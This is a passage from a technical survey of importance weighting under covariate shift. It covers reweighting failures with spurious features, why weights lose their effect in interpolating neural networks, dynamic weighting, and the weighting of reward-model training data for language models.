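The scores are a poor measure of the shift, because outcomes are easier to predict at some hospitals than at others. A random forest trained at McLean ranked Massachusetts General's patients almost as well as the model trained at Massachusetts General did, and better than it ranked McLean's own patients. At the other three hospitals, logistic regression did little better than chance even on local patients. When the inputs carry so little information about the outcome, reweighting the training data cannot help much.

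An earlier example comes from drug discovery, where chemists often train a model on one family of compounds and then move on to another. McGaughey, Walters and Goldman (2016), in *Understanding covariate shift in model performance*, tested KLIEP weights on five datasets from the company Vertex, covering properties such as solubility and unwanted effects on the heart. They sorted the compounds by registration date, trained a logistic regression on the first 75% and predicted the rest. They also checked two conditions for weighting to matter, and found that a classifier could tell the early compounds from the later ones with high accuracy and that the estimated weights varied widely. Weighting still did not improve the model on any of the five datasets.

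McGaughey and colleagues also used a sixth dataset, of more than 7,000 public measurements on inhibitors of the enzyme beta-secretase. They divided the compounds into two clusters by chemical structure, trained on one cluster and predicted the other. This is a cleaner test than a split by date, which may also pick up changes in how a laboratory runs its tests. Splitting on the inputs alone leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. A classifier could tell the clusters apart with 90% accuracy, so the shift was not small. The weighted model classified 82.95% of compounds correctly and the unweighted model 82.73%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

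This result is a little puzzling, because weights for such different populations should normally make predictions worse if they don't improve them. If the inputs were normally distributed with equal variances, 90% accuracy would imply a mean squared weight of about 700. KLIEP builds its weights from a limited number of smooth functions, so its estimates were probably much flatter than the true density ratio. Flat weights change the fitted model little. The weights also reflected every difference in structure between the clusters, whether or not it affected how strongly a compound inhibits the enzyme.

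## How reweighting can fit spurious structure

A learner that reweights can fit spurious patterns at two stages. When it estimates the weights, it can use features that separate the source from the target but are unrelated to the outcome, such as the make of a recording device. When it trains the predictor, a large model can memorize the few heavily weighted examples and keep using a misleading feature for the rest.

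### Weights that follow the recording device

Suppose both hospitals use two makes of blood-pressure monitor, A and B, which give identical readings. The first hospital uses A for 95% of its patients, and the second uses B for 95%. If the records include the make, being measured with B multiplies a patient's weight by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and being measured with A divides it by 19.

In the earlier example, 1,000 source patients with weights based on age had an effective sample size of 500. If the weights also include the make of monitor, which is unrelated to age, it falls to 28. The 50 patients measured with B now have 95% of the total weight, and the ten of them who are 65 or older have 57%. These weights are the exact density ratio, so the importance-weighting identity still holds. But most of the loss of precision comes from matching the make, which has nothing to do with heart disease.

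If each hospital used only one make, no source patient would match any target patient on every input. The support condition would fail and every source patient would have a true weight of zero, even though their records would still be just as informative about heart disease.

### Which variables the weights should use

Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues saw something similar with the Belgian pupils. When they first estimated the weights from all their variables, the model separated Flemish from Walloon pupils almost perfectly. Much of this separation came from two variables, computers per pupil and school autonomy. Flemish schools averaged 1.25 computers per pupil, compared with 0.47 in Wallonia, and had more autonomy. In a linear regression, neither variable did much to explain financial literacy.

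They then tried two smaller sets of variables for the weights. One left out computers and autonomy, and the other kept only the ten variables most closely related to the outcome. For each set, they also tested two standard remedies for extreme weights. Trimming clips the weights at their 5th and 95th percentiles. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the variables with fewer combinations that retain 80% of their variation. The table shows root mean squared errors for Walloon pupils' maths scores. The unweighted model's error was 51.5.

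| Variables used for the weights | Raw weights | Trimmed | PCA | PCA and trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.6 | 64.1 | 61.4 | 61.2 |
| All except computers and autonomy | 61.1 | 59.9 | 56.5 | 55.7 |
| Ten most related to the outcome | 54.2 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 53.1 |

Compared with no weights, raw weights from all the variables had the same effect as adding an independent error of about 41 points, or roughly a year of schooling, to each prediction. Using only the ten related variables reduced this to about 17 points. Trimming the original weights only reduced it to 38 points, because trimming limits the size of the weights but does little to change which pupils get the large ones. A Flemish pupil who has a high weight because their school has few computers still has a high weight after trimming.

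The weights also made the model overconfident. Its 95% prediction intervals should contain about 95% of the true scores. They contained 91% without weights, but only 38% with raw weights from all the variables. PCA and trimming raised that 38% to 72%. The best weighted model, which used the ten related variables with PCA and trimming, reached 89%.

How the model uses the weights probably explains much of this. It treats a score with a weight of 100 as the average of 100 pupils' scores, so it underestimates how much individual scores vary.

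Restricting the variables can also leave out a relevant one. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues judged relevance by linear regression, which can miss a variable that matters only in combination with others. If the weights ignore a relevant variable, the weighted sample no longer matches the target on that variable, and a misspecified model can converge to the wrong fit. In this application the restriction clearly helped, but no weighted version beat the unweighted model.

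### Averaging the weights over irrelevant features

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* develops a more systematic approach in three stages:

1. Use labelled source data to learn a summary u = R(x) that has fewer dimensions than x and keeps the information relevant to the outcome.
2. Train a source-versus-target classifier on the summaries, and calculate the weights from it.
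3. Train the predictor on the weighted summaries.

The weight of a summary is the average of the original weights of all source inputs that share it:

> r(u) = pₜ(u) / pₛ(u) = Eₛ[w(X) | U = u]

In the monitor example, the relevant summary is the patient's age group. An older patient's weight is 3/19 if the hospital used monitor A and 57 if it used B. The average is 0.95 × 3/19 + 0.05 × 57 = 3, which is the weight from age alone. The same calculation gives 0.5 for younger patients, so the effective sample size returns to 500.

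Averaging is safe if the summary is sufficient, meaning that once we know u, the rest of x tells us nothing more about the outcome. The original weight w(X) then varies independently of Y among patients with the same summary. For a predictor that uses only the summary, replacing w with r therefore leaves the expected weighted loss unchanged. Its variance falls by

> Var[w(X) · ℓ] − Var[r(U) · ℓ] = Eₛ[ℓ² · Var(w(X) | U)]

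The right-hand side is never negative. It is zero only if the original weights don't vary among patients with the same summary, or vary only where the loss is zero. This gain exists even when all the weights are known exactly.

A summary also makes the weights easier to estimate. Suppose there are 20 inputs, a two-dimensional summary, and functions with bounded slopes but no further smoothness. If the samples for estimating the weights and for training each have about n points, the paper's bounds on the excess loss fall roughly as n^(−1/22) with weights from all the inputs and as n^(−1/4) with weights from the summary. Halving the bound takes about four million times as much data with all the inputs and 16 times as much with the summary. These are upper bounds, so actual performance may differ less.

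The bounds make the strong assumption that the learned summary is sufficient. In one simple model, where a single input determines the risk and the learner must identify it, the probability of choosing the wrong input falls exponentially with the number of labels. For general summaries, the paper's bound has additional terms for lost information, and the error in learning the summary again depends on the full number of inputs.

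The experiments compare the full method with three variants. The table shows the percentage of target examples classified correctly.

| Dataset | Summary, weights from summary | Summary, weights from all inputs | Summary, no weights | No summary, weights from all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (simulated) | 97.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| Moon (simulated) | 91.1 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Blood | 74.4 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 50.6 |
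| Breast cancer | 92.2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| Haberman | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Office-Caltech (photographs) | 68.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 37.0 |

The full method scored highest on every dataset, but some of the margins mean little. The breast cancer scores match 59 and 58 correct answers out of 64, and the Haberman scores match 21 and 20 out of 30, so a single case may separate the variants. The experiments also used weights flattened by raising them to a power. For breast cancer the power was 0.1, which turns a weight of 100 into 1.6, so the weights can hardly have mattered there.

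The Moon result is more convincing. Weights from all the inputs made the predictions worse than no weights, while weights from the summary made them better. However, the 1,024 features are all combinations of the same two original inputs, so they add no irrelevant shifts. The gain probably comes mainly from the weights being easier to estimate, not from averaging over irrelevant features.

Office-Caltech is closer to the monitor example, since two of its four collections come from a webcam and a digital SLR camera. In a further test, networks that had already learned general image features from a large photo collection were trained on three of the collections and tested on the fourth. Unweighted training beat the full method by 10 to 17 percentage points on three of the four targets and lost by 8.5 points on the other. The gains from summary weights thus depended heavily on starting from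 an untrained network. The collections may also differ in more than their inputs.

### When the predictor memorises the exceptions

Even with suitable weights, the predictor can rely on a misleading feature. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions neural networks for detecting pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in the X-rays, which were specific to particular hospitals. If those hospitals treat more pneumonia, the tokens predict the disease in the training data even though they show nothing about the lungs.

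Weighting seems a natural remedy because, if the X-rays that contradict the pattern get large weights, a model that relies on the token has a large training loss. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested this idea on two image datasets. Waterbirds combines photographs of birds with new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and the task is to recognise blonde hair, which is much rarer among the men than among the women.

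Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and misleading feature. Sagawa and colleagues weighted every image by the inverse of its group's share, so all four groups had the same total weight. If an image clearly shows which bird it contains, its label doesn't depend on how common each combination is. Moving to a population with equally sized groups is then a covariate shift, and these weights are proportional to the exact density ratio.

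They measured the worst-group error, which is the error in whichever group had the highest error. On CelebA, their smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training images and 25.6% on new ones. As they made the network wider, the training error fell to zero, but the worst-group error on new images rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 features had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, while the models large enough to fit every training image had at least 42.4%. The average test error fell as the models grew, so a user who looked only at the average would have preferred the large models.

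Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size. Reweighting therefore helped the small models substantially but did not make the large ones reliable.

Effective sample size does not explain this failure. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, but only 56 are in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues compared weighting with discarding images at random until every group had 56, which leaves 224. The weighted sample has an effective size of about 650, almost three times as large.

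Yet discarding images worked much better for large models. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best weighted network, a small one trained on all the images, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%, respectively.

### Counting what a model must memorise

Sagawa and colleagues explain the difference by how many examples a model must memorise. In their simulation, 100 noisy core features reflect the true label, and 100 much less noisy spurious features reflect an attribute that matches the label in 90% of 3,000 training examples. A rule based on the core features misclassifies 476 examples (about 16%), while one based on the spurious features misclassifies almost exactly the 300 where the attribute and the label disagree. A model that must fit all 3,000 examples has to memorise those its main rule misclassifies,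 so it has fewer to memorise if it relies on the spurious features.

A small model cannot memorise 300 separate examples. If those examples have large weights, the model has to learn a rule that works for them too, and it can do so using the core features. In the simulation, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the largest models levelled off at about 55%.

Two changes to the simulation support this explanation. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with pure noise, larger models no longer had a higher worst-group error. The same happened when they made the groups equally large. With equal groups, a model using the spurious rule would have to memorise 1,500 examples, while one using the core rule would still have to memorise only 476. Discarding images has a similar effect, because it removes examples that the spurious rule would have classified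 correctly.

They also prove a version of the argument for linear classifiers. Each example has many noise features, which the model can use to fit that example without affecting its other predictions. Among all the models that fit every example, training selects the one with the smallest coefficients θ. Memorising an example adds to the size of θ, and for suitable constants γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃,

> some model that uses the spurious feature but not the core feature has ‖θ‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ · (number of exceptions)
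>
> every model that uses the core feature but not the spurious one has ‖θ‖² ≥ γ₃ · (number of examples)

If exceptions to the spurious rule are rare enough, the model relies on it. The weights appear in neither bound because this kind of model converges to the same classifier with or without them when it fits every example. The theorem guarantees a worst-group error of at least two thirds, but only if fewer than about one example in 2,000 is an exception and the spurious feature has almost no noise. In a comparable setting without noise features, the weighted model's worst-group error is below one quarter.

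These experiments date from 2020 and used networks that are small by current standards. They show that a larger model can make weighting less effective, but the size at which this happens depends on the data and the training. Sagawa and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation lowered the worst-group error of large models but raised their average error.

### Weights that change the margin

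Weights can influence a model that fits every example if they change what counts as a fit. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators*, study a linear model whose labels are +1 and −1. They multiply an exception's label instead of its loss, so the model must output 20, say, where it would otherwise output 1. This leaves a larger margin for error on similar new examples.

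They prove upper and lower bounds on each group's error that match up to constants. If the core and spurious features are equally strong, the error in group g behaves like

> exp(−c · α_g · n_g · R²/d), with α_g = n_g · m_g² / (n₁ · m₁² + n₂ · m₂²)

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group, m_g multiplies their labels, R measures the total strength of the features, d is the number of inputs and c is a constant. The shares α₁ and α₂ add up to 1, so a larger multiplier for the exceptions lowers their error and raises the error of the majority.

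One simulation has 190 majority examples and 10 exceptions. The table shows α_g · n_g for different multipliers. A higher value means a lower error.

| Exceptions' multiplier relative to the majority's | Exceptions | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unweighted) | 0.5 | 180.5 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 82.0 |
| 19 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 40 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

A multiplier of 5 gives the exceptions more than half of their possible gain, while the majority keeps nearly half of its original value. At 19, the ratio of the group sizes, the groups are equal. Above 19, the majority becomes the worst group and the exceptions gain almost nothing more. The simulation had the same turning point.

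Discarding majority examples until each group has 10 would give both groups a value of 5, which is not clearly different from 9.5 because the constants are unknown. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer discarding data to this kind of weighting. The theory requires at least on the order of n² inputs and core features at least as strong as the spurious ones. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulation, however, the spurious features were much cleaner than the core ones.

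### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues took ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on a large photo collection, and trained it on versions of Waterbirds without reweighting the examples. They then tested it on the usual images and on images with the background replaced by plain grey. The table shows accuracy in the worst group.

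| Training images where background matches bird | Usual test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

With grey backgrounds, all three networks recognised the birds almost equally well, even the one that had never seen an exception. That network failed on the usual images because its last layer, which combines the learned features into a prediction, gave the background too much influence.

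Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep the trained network fixed and retrain only the last layer, which amounts to a logistic regression, on a small set of labelled images in which all the groups are equally common. The background no longer predicts the label in this set, so using it doesn't improve the last layer's predictions. The method matched or beat the best existing methods on standard benchmarks for misleading features, with much less computation.

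The method works only if the network has learned the relevant features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to recognise, and whose bottom half showed the object that defined the label. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network's worst-group accuracy was zero. A logistic regression trained on the network's internal features with balanced data still recovered the label well if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It did much less well for cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, the regression worked for all three types of object.

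Balancing can thus remove a model's reliance on a misleading feature, whether it is applied to the full training set, as in the first row of the table, or only to the data for the last layer. But the analyst must know which feature is misleading, and must have outcome labels for the balanced set and enough exceptions to fill the smaller groups. If only the last layer is retrained, the images should also be new to the network, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training images worked less well. A likely reason is that the network has already memorised the exceptions among them.

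Density-ratio weights use none of this information. Given unlabelled images from a target population with equal groups, a source-versus-target classifier could in principle learn that waterbirds on land are more common in the target. But it would have to recognise the bird as well as the background, which is the original task without the labels. A classifier that uses only the background would give a waterbird on land the same weight as a landbird on land, so the background would remain just as misleading.

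Restricting the weights to relevant variables doesn't solve this problem either. The background is strongly related to the label in the source data, so it would probably be among the ten variables most related to the outcome, and a summary learned from source labels would probably keep it. The number of computers at a Flemish school was easy to rule out because it had little relation to the scores. But an X-ray token that appears with pneumonia throughout the training data looks just like a relevant feature, and only outside knowledge or labelled exceptions can show that it isn't.

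## Why weights can lose their effect in neural networks

Even weights based on the right variables can have no effect on a network that fits all of its training data. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each, and weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights clearly influenced the share of test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes over the training data), that share no longer followed the weights.

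Networks trained with different weights also largely agreed on individual images. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine runs for each of 17 weightings, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed on the label of a test image. Among runs with the same weights but different random starting points, 78% agreed. Majority votes vary less than single runs, so this comparison could miss a small effect of the weights, but not a large one.

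They found the same pattern when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, however, BERT's predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. People normally train it on such a task for three or four epochs, at which point the weights would still have had an effect.

These were class weights, which correct for label shift, not density ratios of the inputs. It is almost always clear from a photograph whether it shows a cat or a dog, so the ideal predictions barely depend on the weights, much as in the well-specified models of Ge and colleagues. To rule this out as the reason for the weights' small effect, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels. The weights still made little difference, because the network fitted the flipped labels too.

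### How the weights fade

An example with two training points shows the mechanism. A negative example lies at x = −1 and a positive one at x = 1. The classifier computes θx + b and predicts "positive" above zero, so its threshold is at −b/θ. Each example's margin is its output multiplied by its label, which gives u = θ + b for the positive example and v = θ − b for the negative one. For correct and confident predictions, the logistic loss is close to exp(−margin), so the weighted loss is about

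> w₊ · exp(−u) + w₋ · exp(−v)

If gradient descent starts from zero and takes small steps on this loss, the margins grow as

> u = ln(1 + 2w₊t) and v = ln(1 + 2w₋t)

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The table uses w₊ = 1 and w₋ = 1/256.

| t | Positive example's margin | Negative example's margin | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 0.6 | −0.80 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.4 | −0.39 |
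| 1 million | 14.5 | 9.0 | −0.24 |
| 1 trillion | 28.3 | 22.8 | −0.11 |

The difference between the margins levels off at ln 256, or about 5.5, while both margins keep growing, so the threshold drifts towards zero, where unweighted training puts it from the start. But the drift is so slow that the weights still have some effect at any realistic stopping time.

The same happens with any data that a linear boundary can separate:

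1. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its coefficients by a larger number lowers the loss further. The length of the coefficient vector, ‖θ‖, therefore grows without limit.
2. An example with weight w at distance m from the boundary contributes about w · exp(−‖θ‖m), which equals exp(−(‖θ‖m − ln w)). The weight only subtracts a constant from a quantity that keeps growing.
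3. The examples closest to the boundary come to dominate the loss. The boundary therefore approaches the maximum-margin separator, the one whose nearest training examples are as far away as possible.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter argument. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including an example three times, and extra copies don't change which separator lies farthest from its nearest points.

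Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that a linear classifier approaches this separator at a rate of 1/log t for any bounded, positive weights. For a class of neural networks, they prove that as an L2 penalty (on the squared size of the parameters) shrinks to zero, the smallest margin relative to the size of the parameters reaches the same maximum under any such weights. This result is weaker because two networks can have the same smallest margin and still disagree on new inputs.

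### Regression without a margin

The argument is simpler for regression with squared loss. If a model can fit every training point exactly, that fit has zero loss under any positive weights. An overparameterised model has many such fits, so the weights could in principle still affect which one gradient descent finds. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that for linear models they don't. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) Each step changes the coefficients by

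> learning rate · Σ qᵢ · (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) · xᵢ

where qᵢ is the weight of example i. Every step therefore adds some multiple of each training input to the coefficients, and the weights affect only the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one sum of such multiples fits all the examples, so weighted and unweighted training end at the same model.

The proof also covers methods that change the weights during training, such as by repeatedly raising the weights of the examples or groups with the highest current loss, as long as every weight settles at a positive value. In a small demonstration, Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 coefficients on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Unweighted training, fixed weights and adaptive weights all led to the same coefficients.

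In neural networks, the difference between weighted and unweighted predictions provably shrinks to zero as the layers become wider. This result applies to extremely wide networks that behave almost like linear models throughout training. Networks used in practice usually change their internal features more during training, so the theorem only suggests what may happen to them.

### Stopping early and penalising large parameters

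Anything that keeps the margins from growing preserves the effect of the weights. If a penalty stops θ at 5 in the two-point example and leaves b free, the threshold stays at about −0.55. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, restored none of it. The theory predicts this, because dropout does not penalise large parameters.

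They were not satisfied with this remedy because it makes the effect of the weights depend on an unrelated setting. In the two-point example, a weaker penalty that stopped θ at 10 would halve the shift in the threshold, even with the same weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), which repeated some of the experiments, found that an L2 penalty restored the effect only when the training classes were balanced, but unbalanced classes are a common reason to use weights.

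Byrd and Lipton found that the weights still affected a residual network, a common type of image network, after 1,000 epochs, but not when they removed its batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. This difference remains unexplained. They first suspected that batch normalisation limited the size of the parameters, but the last layer's parameters grew large even with it.

Byrd and Lipton found that discarding examples had a lasting effect but weighting them did not. When they removed part of one class, the network assigned more images to the other, and weights meant to compensate for the imbalance didn't undo this. By the maximum-margin argument, removing examples can move the separator because it can remove the ones nearest the boundary, while a small positive weight leaves them in place.

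Zhai and colleagues prove that a penalty too small to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data leaves the final model close to the unweighted one. Lai and Muthukumar's method of multiplying the labels of rare examples works without a penalty. In their theory, adding a ridge penalty changes the error bounds only by constant factors, but in their simulations it lowered the worst-group error.

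### What the weights can still contribute

Xu and colleagues identify two situations in which weights matter. If no linear boundary separates the training data, the weights determine where a linear model makes its errors, as in Shimodaira's theory. If the data are separable but training stops after a limited time, the weights influence the size of each example's margin at that point.

They connect those margins to the error on the target. For a network with H layers and any threshold γ > 0, with high probability,

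> target error ≤ (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · [1 if example i has a margin below γ, otherwise 0] + C · √(Eₛ[w²]) / (γ · H^((H−1)/2) · √n) + smaller terms

Here w is the true density ratio, margins are relative to the size of the parameters, and C is the largest size of an input. The first term counts the training examples that lie too close to the boundary, with those typical of the target counted most heavily. Training with importance weights lowers this term by giving the examples typical of the target larger margins, but only while the weights have an effect. The second term contains the mean squared value of w, and for a given γ no choice of training weights can reduce this term.

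The analysis supports combining weights with early stopping, but only through an upper bound. The experiments used a network with five hidden units on two-dimensional data. The analysis also shows that the weights that speed up training most are large for examples near the boundary. These need not be the examples most typical of the target, so a weighting that speeds up training can be poor at correcting for covariate shift, and vice versa.

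### A loss with a heavier tail

Wang and colleagues blame the exponential tail of the usual loss, not the size of the model. They replace it with a loss that falls as 1/margin once the margin is large. In the two-point example, gradient descent then makes the margins grow as

> u ≈ (6w₊t)^(1/3) and v ≈ (6w₋t)^(1/3)

The ratio of the margins now settles at the cube root of the ratio of the weights. With weights of 256 to 1, the margin ratio is about 6.3, and the threshold stays at −0.73 no matter how long training continues.

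The cube root also means that ordinary importance weights may be too small. In their theory, the source has τ times as many examples of one class as of the other, and the target has equal numbers. They prove that weighting the rare class by about τ³, or about 1,000 when the ratio is 10 to 1, leads to a low error if the classes are far enough apart. The maximum-margin separator misclassifies at least an eighth of target examples once the imbalance is severe. The proof applies to linear models and requires at least on the order of n³ input features for n training examples, far more than most datasets have.

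The experiments trained neural networks on two image tasks. The first was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data. The second used 2% of the CelebA portraits, in which the four groups differed greatly in size. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on balanced test sets for networks trained until they fitted every training image. "Enlarged weights" are the importance weights raised to the power 1.5 in the first task and 2 in the second.

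| Weights | Cats and dogs, usual loss | Cats and dogs, heavier tail | CelebA, usual loss | CelebA, heavier tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Importance weights | 57.8 | 60.4 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| Enlarged weights | 57.4 | 63.0 | 78.7 | 82.7 |

With the heavier-tailed loss, the weights clearly had an effect and improved both models. But without weights, the new loss did worse than the usual one, so part of the improvement only made up for this. On cats and dogs, ordinary importance weights with the new loss only matched unweighted training with the usual loss. The enlarged weights beat that unweighted baseline by 2.5 points on cats and dogs and by 3.1 on CelebA.

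Early stopping did as well with less effort. Networks trained with the usual loss and ordinary importance weights scored 62.5% on cats and dogs and 84.9% on CelebA when training was stopped at the best point. But Wang and colleagues needed validation images with known class or group labels to find that point.

Discarding images again worked well. On CelebA, training with the usual loss on equal numbers of images from each group gave an average accuracy of 82.3%, about the same as a carefully tuned version of the new loss. Accuracy in the worst group was 72.1%, compared with 53.3% for the tuned loss. This agrees with the results of Sagawa and colleagues on the full dataset.

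This positive result is compatible with the negative result of Zhai and colleagues, who conclude that progress requires either methods other than reweighting or new losses designed for it. The heavier-tailed loss is one such loss.

### Whether size itself protects against a shift

If weighting the training examples has no effect on a large network, it matters how well the network performs under a shift without it. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* studies this in a simplified model of a neural network, which passes the inputs through a layer of fixed random weights and fits a ridge regression to that layer's outputs. The number of random features corresponds to the width of a network. The paper proves that once the model has enough features to fit every training example, adding more never raises its error on the target distribution.

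Without a ridge penalty, the target error is also an exact linear function of the source error as the number of features grows. A wider model that predicts better at the first hospital then also predicts better at the second. Researchers have seen similar linear relationships with real networks. In one comparison that the paper cites, each additional percentage point of accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 test images tended to come with a gain of 1.7 points on a newly collected set.

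The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, a linear true relation and coefficients that point in a random direction. Under these assumptions, no misleading feature makes the labels easier to fit. This may be why Sagawa and colleagues found the opposite result, that worst-group error rose as their networks grew. If the shift changes the overall scale of the inputs, the bias can also increase with the number of features. The paper studies only unweighted models, so it shows that size helps, but not that weights would be useless at a given size.

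*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) analyzes linear models that fit every example with the smallest possible coefficients. It divides the input directions into k major ones, which carry the signal, and a long tail of minor ones. The inputs' variance in the target is α times its source value along the major directions and β times its source value along the minor ones. The shift reduces the variance of the predictions if one factor is below 1 and the other is at most 1, and increases it if one is above 1 and the other is at least 1.

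Additional parameters protect only against shifts in the minor directions. These shifts do little harm as long as β is small compared with R/n, where R measures how many minor directions share the variance. With 1,000 examples and R = 100,000, β must be well below 100, ignoring constants. The tolerable size of α doesn't depend on R. The variance of an extremely overparameterised model behaves as in ordinary regression on the k major directions, so by the trace formula, it doubles when the target's variance doubles in all k directions. A larger model can therefore still perform well if the second hospital's scanner produces a different pattern of faint noise, but not if its patients differ much more in age.

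### Weights that change during training

Some researchers now estimate the weights while the network trains. In dynamic importance weighting, the learner goes through the following steps for each small batch of training examples:

1. Compute the network's current loss on each example in the batch, and on a batch of labelled examples from the target.
2. Choose weights that make the distribution of the training losses match that of the target losses.
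3. Update the network with those weights.

*Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) made this practical for large datasets. Their earlier version solved the second step completely for every batch. The new one starts from each example's previous weight and usually makes only one update towards the solution. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, this cut the time per epoch from about 20,500 seconds to 980, compared with 750 for unweighted training.

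In one experiment, 40% of the ImageNet training labels were replaced with wrong ones, and 20,000 correctly labelled images were kept as the target sample. Unweighted training classified 57.7% of test images correctly, while the best version of the tested method classified 65.9% correctly. A network trained on the 20,000 clean images alone reached only 11.6%.

On CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, the method gave most mislabelled images weights close to zero, which amounts to discarding them. The results on weights losing their effect don't apply here, because they require every weight to stay positive. This is an unusually favourable case for weighting, and it is not a covariate shift, because wrong labels change P(Y|X). Under a covariate shift between two hospitals with similar patients, few true weights are close to zero.

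The choice of weights also explains less of the improvement than the total gain suggests. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, accuracy was 62.9% without weights, 82.7% with random weights and 87.1% with the best version of the method. Random weights therefore produced about four fifths of the gain, even though they don't depend on whether a label is right. They presumably help by making it harder for the network to memorise individual examples. Fang and colleagues also tested a shift in class frequencies, but they reported no unweighted model trained on the same data, so those results don't show whether weighting helped.

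### Weighting the ratings of a language model's answers

Fang and colleagues note that Lodkaew and colleagues adapted dynamic weighting to language models in 2025. Training these models can create a covariate shift. Developers often train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, using ratings of answers from an early version of the language model. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As the language model changes, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from, although people may still rate any given answer the same way.

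The importance weight of an answer is the probability that the current language model gives it, divided by the probability that the early version gave it. Developers can calculate both exactly, so they don't need to estimate a density ratio. A reward model trained for only one or two epochs would also stop before the weights had much time to lose their effect.

The variance of the weights is a greater obstacle. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the answer's weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the mean squared ratio is 1.02 at every token, the mean squared weight of a 200-token answer is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52, and 10,000 rated answers have an effective sample size of about 190. If people compare two independently generated answers, each pair's weight is the product of the two answers' weights, and the mean squared weight rises to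 about 2,750. Full weights are practical only while the language model stays very close to its early version. Once it drifts further, developers would have to clip or flatten the weights and accept some bias, or collect new ratings.

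## What happens when the input-output relation changes too

The importance-weighting identity uses labels from the first hospital to estimate a loss at the second. This works only if patients with the same readings have the same risk at both. Suppose they may not, and let Lₛ(x) and Lₜ(x) be a model's average loss on source and target patients with input x. Then

> expected loss on the target = Eₛ[w(X) · ℓ(f(X), Y)] + Eₜ[Lₜ(X) − Lₛ(X)]

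When the input-output relation changes too, a model's expected loss on the target data is the sum of two terms. The first is the loss the model would have on target inputs if the source relation still held, and weighting the source data estimates it. The second is the difference in loss caused by the change in the relation. This term is zero under covariate shift. Otherwise it depends on target labels, and neither more source data nor better weights will reduce it.

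### One predictor, two verdicts

Suppose x records whether a patient takes a certain drug, y records whether they have a side effect, and the model can only predict one number for everyone. At the first hospital, 20% of patients take the drug. All of them have the side effect, and nobody else does. At the second hospital, 80% take the drug. Trained on the first hospital's data with squared loss and no weights, the model predicts the average of y there, 0.2. The importance weights are 4 for patients who take the drug and 0.25 for everyone else, so the model predicts 0.8 when trained with them.

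If the relation is the same at both hospitals, 80% of the second hospital's patients have the side effect and the weighted prediction is exact. But suppose only 20% of the users there have it. The target average is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the unweighted prediction is off by 0.04 and the weighted one by 0.64. The unweighted model is nearly right by luck, because the larger number of users and the lower risk per user almost cancel. Weighting corrects only for the larger number of users. It gives the better prediction when more than 62.5% of the second hospital's users have the side effect.

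The table adds a model that predicts separately for users and non-users. It shows the squared difference between the prediction and the true average outcome at each input, averaged over target patients.

| Model | Relation stays the same | Users' risk falls to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted constant (0.2) | 0.520 | 0.008 |
| Weighted constant (0.8) | 0.160 | 0.416 |
| Separate predictions (0 and 1) | 0 | 0.512 |

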